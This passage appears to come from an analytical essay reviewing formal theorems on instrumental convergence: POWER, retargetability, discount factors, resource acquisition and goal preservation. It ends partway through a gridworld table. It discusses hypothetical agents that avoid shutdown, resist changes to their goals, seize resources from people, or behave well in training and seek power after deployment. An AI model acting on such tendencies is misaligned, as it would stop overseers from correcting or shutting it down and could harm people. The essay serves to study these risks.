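A full orbit includes every way of assigning rewards to states. Designers usually reward features, such as points scored or items collected, rather than individual states, and most rearrangements of such a reward function would look arbitrary. A more realistic comparison rearranges only the weights on the features.

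The theorems can still apply, for example to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. Suppose the player maximizes a reward that depends on which items it holds at the end, with a positive weight on each kind. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least three times as many arrangements of the weights favor leaving the first room as favor staying.

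The positive weights matter because if every item carries a penalty, the best result is to finish with nothing. Swapping penalties between items doesn't change that, so no arrangement of the weights makes collecting items worthwhile. Features can also fail to distinguish between most of the available options. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is running or shut down, a thousand outcomes for a running agent count as one. Of the two ways to assign the weights, one then favors running and the other favors shutdown.

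The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on which outcomes the reward function can tell apart, and it can also disappear when the function distinguishes too many. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and the reward can depend on the complete record of presses. Of the 1,024 possible records, 512 begin with each button. This is true even if pressing one of the buttons at the first step shuts the agent down and makes the next nine presses useless, so neither choice leads to more records than the other.

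Thorstad uses a similar point as an objection. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, perhaps internal processes such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions favor entering it. Thorstad argues that this weakens the theorems as evidence of danger whether or not agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, there is an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead treat all its states as about equally good, then counting states is a poor guide to behavior, and the argument about shutdown relies on the same kind of count.

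The second alternative is more plausible, as feature-based rewards show. If a reward function ignores the differences between dreams, Dreamland counts as a single option. Many different outcomes may still remain outside Dreamland if the reward depends on things that only a running agent can affect. The count has to use distinctions that the agent's goals could plausibly make, and the theorems don't specify those distinctions.

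### Whether rearranged goals say anything about real ones

Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He suggests that the most natural way to make the count of permutations relevant is to assume that the agent could easily have had one of the others. He doubts this for an agent that can learn values and has had reasonably good training. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a permutation in which robbery is mildly good, but he wasn't close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favor a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

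Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note in a footnote that their definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they add that the count doesn't reflect that designers usually try to write a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. In the comments on his essay, Turner also says that he isn't claiming to know which variants people are likely to specify.

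This reply is reasonable but limited. The theorems show that a designer who wants a patient, optimal agent to accept shutdown often has to choose from a small minority of the possible arrangements, but they don't show how hard that choice is. A designer can find such an arrangement immediately by giving shutdown the highest reward, though the agent would then do little else. It is harder to specify an agent that does useful work and still accepts shutdown when asked. How much harder depends on how designers express goals and how training turns them into behavior. In 2023, Turner added the same warning to this essay as to his earlier one with Riggs, and pointed readers to his later work with Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimality.

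## Formal results for agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find optimal policies because they explore only part of their environment, plan imperfectly and learn from limited experience. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and an appendix to their paper adapts POWER to agents that don't know everything they could do.

### POWER with hidden actions

Ordinary POWER counts anything that some policy could achieve. For example, some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery in any useful sense because you don't know which ticket to buy. Turner and colleagues therefore introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor γ and returns the best policy the agent knows about. They then average over reward functions as before, but use these policies instead of optimal ones.

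In their example, an agent can go left or right from its starting state. On the left, half of the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, another leads to end state 4, and all the others, an astronomically large number, lead to end state 5. An agent that tries actions at random soon finds end states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find 3 or 4.

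Under uniform IID reward, an optimal agent has POWER 3/4 on the right, where it can choose among three end states, and 2/3 on the left. An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions still has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right. If both agents are patient, the optimal one goes right for 3/5 of reward functions and the other goes left for 2/3 of them. At γ = 0, each goes left for half of reward functions. Patience therefore makes both agents favor the side with more options, but only the options an agent knows how to reach count. Someone who counted every option in the environment would wrongly predict that the second agent, when patient, usually goes right.

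The function pol can also represent an agent that values distant reward fully but plans only one step ahead. In the candy problem, this agent compares the candy reward with the reward of the waiting state, so half of reward functions lead it to wait. A strictly myopic agent makes the same choices, so an observer can't tell from behavior in this problem whether an agent ignores the future or can't plan for it.

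### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure, optimal or not, that takes a parameter, usually a reward or utility function, and chooses among outcomes with some probability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

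A stronger version requires n such rearrangements for each orbit. Each must produce a setting that the model allows, and no two may produce the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the settings that favor B then outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1 in every orbit. Their proof uses the same counting argument as the proof for optimal policies.

A Boltzmann-rational agent satisfies the definition. It chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually picks a good outcome but sometimes a bad one. Suppose Pac-Man's death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. The agent then chooses death with probability 0.993. If death and the cherry swap utilities, that probability falls to 0.007. Survival is more likely than death in four of the six possible arrangements of these utilities, just as for an optimal agent.

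A procedure that always chooses death, whatever the utilities, fails the definition because no rearrangement changes its choice.

The definition covers many kinds of agents. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six arrangements. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favors survival in two arrangements and is evenly split in the other four. This satisfies the theorem because ties aren't counted. Even an agent that ignores utilities and picks an ending at random meets the definition, since two of the three endings require survival. So a tendency to end up in the larger set doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a goal.

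### Why a short horizon may not be enough

The theorem includes neither γ nor the environment. The environment affects whether a procedure is retargetable, because a larger set B allows more rearrangements. The discount factor affects only how much each outcome is worth, so shortening an agent's horizon changes the values of its options but not their number. For an imperfect agent, the number of options can matter by itself.

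In a new calculation for the candy problem, the agent has three plans: take the candy, wait and then eat chocolate, or wait and then hug a friend. When γ is close to 0, the two waiting plans are worth almost the same, because most of their value comes from the waiting state's reward. An optimal agent then waits under about half of reward functions. A Boltzmann-rational agent choosing among the three plans waits more often, because two of them begin with waiting. If an advantage of 0.1 in value makes a plan about 2.7 times as likely, the agent waits 56 percent of the time on average. If an advantage of 1 is needed for the same effect, it waits 66 percent of the time. An agent that picks plans at random waits 67 percent of the time at every γ.

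The effect disappears at γ = 0 if the agent applies the same randomness to its two immediate actions instead of its three plans. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination.

Removing the stakes is more reliable here. The earlier argument about swapping the rewards of two equal branches also works for a Boltzmann-rational agent, whether it randomizes over plans or actions.

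### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example of learning is Montezuma's Revenge, the temple game described earlier. They reason about what different procedures would do and use other researchers' findings on two learning algorithms, but don't train any agents themselves for this example.

In their analysis, reward depends on what is on the screen at step 1,000, so the horizon is fixed and γ plays no part. The environment matters because an agent that leaves the first room can reach far more screens, with different rooms, scores and inventories. For a procedure that always reaches the best available screen, they prove that the reward functions that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by at least a factor of the number of screens reachable by leaving divided by the number reachable by staying, rounded down. If the reward came too early for the agent to reach the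 exit, there would be no screens outside the first room to count.

For learning algorithms, the argument depends on how well they explore. DQN, an algorithm from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games, never leaves the first room. Rewards elsewhere can't affect what it learns, so changing them would not make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If this algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room, where the only item is a key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values would make the algorithm train an agent to get the sword instead. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that handles this game much better, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that retargetability generally increases with capability.

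They do prove a result for one simple learner, which tries the five possible first moves, estimates the reward of each and settles on the best. Reward functions that lead it to a move other than "down" outnumber those that lead it to "down" by at least four to one.

This result can imply that a learner usually fails to survive. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down the ladder. A learner whose choice depends only on the reward for its first move usually picks one of the other four moves and dies. A learner whose choice depends on where it ends up usually climbs down, because almost all possible endings require it. A myopic agent can therefore also have a strong tendency, but it comes from the number of immediate moves rather than the future they leave open.

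### Goals that fit the training data

The theorems above count over all rearrangements of a reward function, although training rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that remain. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, that may differ from the reward function used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training is optimal.

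They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training rewards. In a test with the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that

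- the agent's goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely;
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward;
- the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training;
- γ is high enough for at least one state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting.

The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can collect another state's reward many times by revisiting that state. Suppose there are n states for which the agent's discounted number of visits is greater than 1. Whenever shutdown is optimal, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any of these states makes avoiding shutdown better. At least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

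A higher γ makes more distant states count. For a state where the agent can remain forever, the condition is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ) > 1, where k is the number of steps needed to get there. This gives the following thresholds:

| Steps to reach the state | γ must be above | Time horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 step |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 10 | 0.82 | about 6 steps |
| 100 | 0.966 | about 30 steps |

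The required horizon can be much shorter than the distance to a state, because the agent compares a single shutdown reward with an endless series of later rewards. States one step away count at any γ above 0. With ten such states, even an almost myopic agent avoids shutdown for at least 10/11 of the compatible goals, because shutdown is one of eleven options for its next step.

Part of the effect of γ comes from counting the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it repeat forever. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one end state, also a step away, and both rewards are uniform and IID. If the shutdown reward repeats, the agent avoids shutdown half the time at every γ. If the agent collects it once, it avoids shutdown (1+γ)/2 of the time, or 95 percent at γ = 0.9. Neither action keeps more options open, so the agent avoids shutdown only because it then collects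 rewards for longer. With negative rewards the effect would reverse, and a patient agent would choose shutdown to avoid further penalties.

The proof also has a gap. Krakovna and Kramar assume that any rearrangement of rewards among unvisited states leaves a goal compatible with training. This assumption holds in CoinRun if the new level is a separate episode. But if the agent could have reached an unvisited state during training, a goal with a large reward there might have led the agent to go there. Since the agent didn't, that goal is incompatible with its training behavior. The problem is worse for patient agents, because rewards in more of the distant states would have affected what they did in training.

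### Whether reward becomes the goal

In 2023, Turner called his optimal-policy results "practically irrelevant to alignment", based on the argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued there that in many training setups, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash may strengthen its ability to recognize trash and its habit of looking for it, without giving it the goal of maximizing reward. If so, we can predict little about what the trained robot will do from knowing which behavior is optimal for a reward function. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had assumed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

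The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The disagreement depends partly on the algorithm. Value iteration, for example, calculates a policy directly from the reward function, so the theorems on optimal policies apply to its final result. Turner's criticism is stronger for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

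Turner and Tadepalli answer part of this criticism by treating retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. The reward function can then be just an input to training, and the agent needn't care about reward. But the theorem still requires that, for every reward setting under which the trained agent favors the smaller set, some rearrangement of the rewards makes it favor the larger one. For advanced agents, Turner and Tadepalli offer this as speculation, comparing it to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. Their assumption is more plausible than the assumption that agents maximize reward, but it is an empirical claim about training that their paper doesn't test.

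Like the earlier theorems, this one gives every setting equal weight, however likely designers are to choose it. Thorstad (2024) calls this "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Krakovna and Kramar partly remove it, since designers' choices affect which goals fit the training data. But they also assume that all the goals that fit are equally likely, which reintroduces the problem because a learning algorithm may strongly prefer some of them.

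### The training discount and the learned horizon

Krakovna and Kramar use one γ for the whole problem, but a trained system may involve two quantities. The training discount is a number in the learning algorithm that determines how much credit an action gets for later reward. The learned horizon is how far ahead the trained system's own goal extends, if it has a goal.

The γ used in training and the γ the agent learns can differ because training may not reveal which horizon the agent has learned. Suppose every choice in training affects only the next reward and leaves the agent in the same position afterward. The best action is then the same at every γ, so goals with short and long horizons fit the data equally well. Now suppose the agent's only alternative to shutdown is an end state ten steps away, which counts if γ is above 0.82. An agent trained at γ = 0.5 would pass this threshold if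 it had learned a goal with a horizon of 100 steps, while an agent trained at γ = 0.99 would not if it had learned to care only about the next step. The shutdown result depends on the learned γ, which the designer doesn't set directly.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that highly capable systems will probably develop broadly scoped goals, including goals that extend over long periods, which suggests that the learned horizon could be very long. A system with such a goal might behave well throughout training to avoid penalties and seek power only after deployment. That plan requires a goal that extends beyond the training episodes, whatever discount the designers used. The argument is informal and doesn't establish how often training would produce such goals.

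Training could also lead an agent to value a convergent behavior for its own sake. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scenario in which agents learn to prioritize staying alive and gaining resources because this helped them in their training tasks. To distinguish this from a learned long time horizon, researchers would have to vary the delay before survival leads to reward and see whether the agent's choices change.

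## Which convergent behaviors the formal models predict

The results so far mostly concern two of the five convergent behaviors, avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. An agent could do both without gathering resources, protecting its goals or making itself more capable. Researchers have formal results on those three behaviors too, but most come from models with no discount factor γ, so finding the effect of a shorter horizon takes extra calculation.

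### Self-preservation

Turner and colleagues derive self-preservation by modeling shutdown as a terminal state, one the agent can never leave. Corollary 6.14 then implies that a patient agent avoids shutdown for most reward functions. The argument uses no other fact about shutdown, so it would apply equally to a locked room in which the agent keeps running but can do only one thing.

If operators pause a system for one step and then restart it exactly where it was, the earlier bound on reversible moves implies that the paused and running states have almost the same POWER when γ is close to 1. Under the theory, a patient agent therefore has a reason to resist permanent shutdown but almost none to resist a short pause, unless the operators use the pause to change its goals. An agent with a separate drive to stay switched on might resist both.

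### Resource acquisition

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Their theorems that hold for every γ are hard to apply to resource gathering, because they require futures that match step by step and gathering takes time.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, build a model and prove a version of the claim in it. The model's universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent has a utility function for each region and picks the strategy that leads to the highest total utility in the final state.

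The regions make it possible to ask what an agent does in a place it doesn't care about, meaning one whose state makes no difference to its utility. The answer depends on whether that place offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- If a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
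- If the new resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- If the agent cares about the region a little, every optimal strategy still takes resources from it, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

A toy "Bit Universe" illustrates this. Each region is a string of 0s and 1s, and the agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others. If it gives one region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it burns the bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In both cases,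 people who lived in that region and preferred some other pattern would lose out.

The model has no discounting, because only the final state matters and the agent chooses when to stop. Delay therefore doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since they take energy to build and return it later. But the formal definition requires every action to give back the resources it used, which building a panel doesn't do. Read literally, the theorems cover harvests with no net loss of resources at any step, but not investments that recover their resources only later.

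Those investments are the ones a short horizon should discourage. Suppose an agent can give up one unit of reward now to build a panel that yields 0.1 units per step forever, starting d steps later. This is worthwhile if

0.1 · γ^d/(1−γ) > 1.

γ must be above 0.909 (a horizon of 11 steps) when d = 1, and above 0.944 (about 18 steps) when d = 10. An agent with a horizon of five steps would build neither panel, but it might still pick up fuel it could use on the next step.

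### What random desires favor

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, checks Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. Sia's desires assign a number to each of finitely many possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could turn out. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is equally likely to fall above or below that value by any given amount. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Because the worlds include Sia's own choices, it can like or dislike an act for its own sake. The model has no discount factor γ, so Sia may care as much about the distant future as about the next minute.

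In a single decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, Sia is biased toward those that leave less to chance, at least if the desires follow a normal distribution. Suppose one act leads to a certain world and two others each lead to an even gamble between two worlds. By a new calculation, Sia picks the certain act 37 percent of the time and each gamble 32 percent of the time. A gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to be middling, while the certain act's value is a single random number, so it is more often the highest or the lowest of the three.

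Gallow sees no reason for this bias to favor resources or technology. The bias may even work against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter.

Sequences of choices produce a stronger bias. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for them have the same distribution, it waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because the best prize usually comes later. A patient agent with IID reward waits equally often. This result is consistent with the even odds between any two acts, because Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

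The same reasoning can favor resources. If nine of ten equally likely plans begin with buying a tool, Sia will probably buy the tool. Gallow finds no general bias toward resources because not every decision is like this. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources only delays her. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get their stronger result by assuming that the harvest is free and that the agent cares little about where it happens, whereas Sia may have strong preferences about the harvest itself.

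Survival can conflict with keeping options open. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds and normally distributed desires, a new calculation gives a 64 percent chance that Sia plays in the first round. The possibility of a further choice makes playing more likely than taking the safe option.

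This result assumes that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent, so that surviving one round and surviving two are as different as any other pair of outcomes. If Sia distinguishes only between being alive and being dead, the second round offers nothing new, and Sia plays exactly half the time. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the distribution over desires was the place to object and asked critics which one they would use instead. Independence seems hard to defend for realistic goals. For example, an agent that wants paperclips would value all worlds with the same number of paperclips about equally.

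### Goal preservation

In an MDP with a fixed reward function, no action can change the agent's goal, so the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover goal preservation. A model that covers it must let the agent change its future goal and must evaluate the result by its current goal.

In Gallow's example of such a decision, Sia can keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Sia may also care about whether its desires change, so there are four possible worlds. Changing its desires leads to one of these worlds for certain, while keeping them lets Sia pick the better of two others. Sia is therefore more likely to keep its desires, and does so with probability 2/3 if the strength of its desire for each world has the same distribution.

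Goal preservation has the same structure as the wrapped-candy problem, so with uniform IID reward and the same timing, the tendency to keep the goal disappears at γ = 0. In this model, preserving a goal is a case of keeping options open, which is some of the best formal support for treating the two as a single tendency. An agent in this model should also be indifferent to having its goal changed if the new goal would lead to the same choices as the old one.

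*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. This is a good reply to the claim that such an agent must be irrational. It has less force against the calculation above, in which Sia still has its original desires when it compares the two futures. Whether real systems make that comparison before their goals change is a separate question.

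### Self-improvement

An appendix by Turner and colleagues comes closest to a result about self-improvement. It returns to the example in which two of five end states are almost impossible to find. For a very patient agent with uniform IID reward, POWER at the start is 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. Better knowledge therefore brings more power, but the example doesn't show that an agent would choose to learn, because learning isn't one of the actions in the model.

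Adding that choice requires a new calculation. Suppose the agent can go straight to any of three end states, or spend one step in a learning state and then go to any of five, including the original three. With uniform IID reward, learning is the better choice for 25 percent of reward functions at γ = 0, 32 percent at γ = 0.5, and 50 percent as γ approaches 1. The share doesn't go higher because the agent can often reach the best end state without learning, though for a patient agent an unnecessary learning step has almost no effect on total return.

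A strictly myopic agent (γ = 0) still chooses to learn a quarter of the time, because learning is one of four immediate actions, each equally likely to have the highest reward. In experiments, the rate that indicates no tendency therefore depends on how many actions are available, and isn't always one half.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent is outside the universe it acts on, so it can't change its own body or mind. They can therefore represent self-improvement only "crudely", as they put it. For example, an agent could act once every hundred turns until it acquired certain resources, and more often after that. They represent death similarly, as an event after which none of the agent's actions have any effect.

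### Power as a common measure

Tarsney suggests that most of the convergent behaviors are forms of power-seeking, and he proves conditions under which agents would seek power as he defines it. His agents move through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of these probability distributions.

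The agent's utility function is random, but Tarsney assumes less about it than Gallow does. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not make a utility function more or less likely, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. The results depend on how one position's range compares with another's:

- If one position offers everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
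- If it extends the other's range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is certain to choose it.
- If it contains only a relabeled copy of the other's range, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, and strictly more likely if the copy lies entirely inside the larger range.

Many pairs of positions fit none of these descriptions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict choices for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 11/12. An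 agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which position most agents would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

This problem disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be easier to predict in agents with a good chance of gaining that much control. The theory predicts much less in a world with many powerful actors, where no agent has a realistic chance of gaining such control and trying to has serious downsides. Agents that already expect a very good outcome also have less reason to seek it.

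His model has no discounting, but we can add it to see how much risk an agent would accept. Suppose an agent gets 0.6 units of reward per step, and an attempt to gain absolute power would raise this to 1 after 20 steps. If the attempt fails, the agent gets no reward from the first step onward. A very patient agent would accept a risk of failure of up to 40 percent. The limit is 35 percent at γ = 0.99 and only 7.5 percent at γ = 0.9.

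### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that the power-seeking theorems don't establish the conclusion needed to argue for catastrophe. Such arguments depend on the claim that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, but Turner and colleagues show at most that agents would avoid shutdown. That would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over. It doesn't explain why the agent would try, since a robot could block its off switch and still do only a harmless task such as making coffee.

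Thorstad considers whether a preference for open options could lead an agent to disempower people, since resources create options and people might take them away. He answers that disempowering people could also close off options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with. He adds that even an agent that valued its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Seeking power in the sense of POWER does not imply catastrophe either, since an agent that wanted to be in a better position to save the whales could also count as seeking it.

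The best available reply is that, in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent takes resources because they are useful elsewhere, whether or not anyone threatens to switch it off. Anyone living in the region it takes them from loses those resources. Tarsney adds that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because one agent can get its way only if the others can't prevent it.

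Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer two arguments that a powerful agent would leave people alone. The first is that it could gain more by trading with them. They agree that it would trade, but only while trade gained it more than taking the resources by force. The second is that there is far more energy elsewhere in the universe. They reply that an agent could collect that energy and Earth's as well, so what matters is whether taking Earth's resources would gain the agent more than it used up. Those resources include around ten million joules of sunlight a day on each square meter of land.

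This reply fills the gap between avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, but only for agents that care little enough about people to meet the condition in the third result. An agent that cares more may leave the region alone, just as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank. His objection therefore still applies to anyone who assumes, without further argument, that advanced systems will care so little. His paper focuses on the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and a footnote offers a longer version that also argues against Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

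### How to tell one tendency from several

The models suggest that if these behaviors come from a single tendency, the agent values survival, resources, its present goal and its own abilities only for the futures they make available, and weighs all those futures with the same γ. Each behavior should then fade as γ or the behavior's stakes approach zero, but the rates may differ because the behaviors differ in how soon they bring benefits and how large those benefits are.

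The earlier formula in γ, d and n shows how large the difference can be. Suppose avoiding shutdown lets an agent choose among ten end states after one intermediate step, while gathering resources lets it choose among ten after 20 steps. The table shows the share of reward functions that favor each behavior under uniform IID reward.

| γ | Avoiding shutdown, d = 1 | Gathering resources, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
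| 0.99 | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |

When γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, resource gathering almost disappears while shutdown avoidance barely changes. The same calculation produces both results, though an experimenter might conclude that the agent has two separate drives.

Separate drives can also be mistaken for a single one, because they weaken together as the time horizon shortens if their rewards all come later. For example, training might give an agent two unrelated goals: to be running at later steps and to have a large stockpile at the end.

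A better test uses one behavior to predict another. If the agent in the table avoids shutdown 87 percent of the time, its γ should be about 0.9, and it should gather resources about 55 percent of the time. If it gathers them 85 percent of the time, a single γ can't explain both rates. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, since separate drives could share the same γ. Stronger tests change the payoff of one behavior at a time, or make two behaviors conflict.

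| Observation or test | If one tendency explains the behaviors | If there are separate drives |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon shortens | All of them fade | All of them fade if every drive pays off later |
| Some behaviors fade sooner than others | Expected if their delays or stakes differ | Also expected |
| Researchers estimate γ from one behavior and use it to predict the others | The prediction is correct after adjusting for delay and stakes | The prediction usually fails, unless the drives share a γ |
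| Survival no longer affects how well the agent achieves its other goals | It stops avoiding shutdown | A drive to survive remains |
| Only the payoff from resources is delayed | Resource gathering weakens by a predictable amount | A drive to hoard for its own sake doesn't change |
| Operators pause the agent briefly and leave its goals alone | A patient agent hardly resists | A drive to stay switched on leads it to resist |
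| A risk to survival opens up better futures | The agent accepts the risk if the gain is large enough | A strong drive to survive leads it to refuse |
| The agent can enter a closed world, such as Thorstad's Dreamland, that serves its goals as well as the outside does | It has no general reason to stay out | A drive to control outside resources keeps it out |
| Training shortens the horizon using only shutdown tasks | The other behaviors weaken too, if the new horizon carries over | Only shutdown avoidance need weaken |

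Some of these tests need careful controls. To give the agent nothing to gain from survival, researchers have to keep its rewards at the same level after shutdown. Otherwise it may avoid shutdown just to collect rewards for longer. The Dreamland test works only if researchers know which differences between outcomes matter to the agent. A behavior that persists at a very short horizon doesn't by itself prove a separate drive, since an imperfect agent that chooses among whole plans can show the same pattern.

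Some versions of the two views also lead to the same predictions, so no test could distinguish them. If each "drive" depends on the agent's goals and horizon exactly as a single tendency would, the views differ only in terminology.

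## Power calculated across gridworlds

In a small environment, a computer can calculate the POWER of every state, even if the layout is too irregular for the symmetry theorems to apply. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo did this in 2022 for a series of gridworlds, first with one agent and then with two.

The agent can move to a neighboring cell or stay where it is. It knows the whole map and its own rewards from the start, so it doesn't need to learn by trial and error. A program draws a uniform IID reward for every cell, then finds the optimal policy by value iteration. Value iteration starts with a guess at each cell's value and repeatedly replaces it with the cell's reward plus γ times the value of the best cell within one move, until the values settle. The program does this for many reward functions, averages the results for each cell and draws them as a heat map.

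### One agent with a short or a long horizon

The smallest example is an empty 3×3 grid. From the center, the agent can reach five cells in one step, counting its own, and no cell is more than two steps away. From a corner, it can reach three cells in one step, and the opposite corner is four steps away. As expected, Harris finds more POWER in the center.

The next example is a maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, the agent has the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends, and it has about the same POWER at every junction. At γ = 0.99, it has the most POWER around the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that each offer four choices, including staying put. One is at least 10 steps from the bottom right corner, while the other is at most 7 steps from any cell. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but the far-sighted agent has more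 at the second.

The same change appears on an irregular 220-cell map shaped like a robot's face. Local junctions have relatively high power when γ is low, and central regions do when γ is high. The horizon therefore affects which places are good for goals in general, as it did at the fork where the larger set of options took longer to reach.

### Whether POWER concentrates

Harris writes that POWER "concentrates" in fewer and fewer states as the horizon grows. Two footnotes suggest this means only that fewer cells are near the top of the range, not that the best cells pull further ahead of the others. One explains that the claim concerns the relative POWER of cells for an agent with a given horizon. The other explains that in an animation running from γ = 0.01 to γ = 0.99, the colors mark the highest and lowest values within each frame. A narrow range of values therefore gets the same contrast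 as a wide one.

At γ = 0.01, almost all the weight is on the next step, so POWER is close to n/(n+1), where n is the number of cells within one move, including the current cell. POWER is therefore about 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a junction with three exits. The gap between the junction and the dead end is about 0.13.

For a long horizon, two results from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an earlier version of their paper, limit the gap. First, POWER can't exceed the expected maximum of one draw per state, which is 31/32 in this maze. Second, they give an exact formula for the POWER an agent loses when it has to pass through a series of states before reaching a better one. An agent that can choose its own route does at least as well, so for a cell k steps from the central junction,

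POWER(cell) ≥ (1−γ^k)/2 + γ^k · POWER(central junction).

With k = 7 and γ = 0.99, the central junction's power can exceed that of any other cell by at most 0.032. The 0.13 gap between the junction and a dead end has therefore shrunk to at most a quarter of its size. The table gives the full range these limits allow.

| Cell in the maze | POWER at γ = 0.01 | POWER at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.67 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
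| Corridor | 0.75 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
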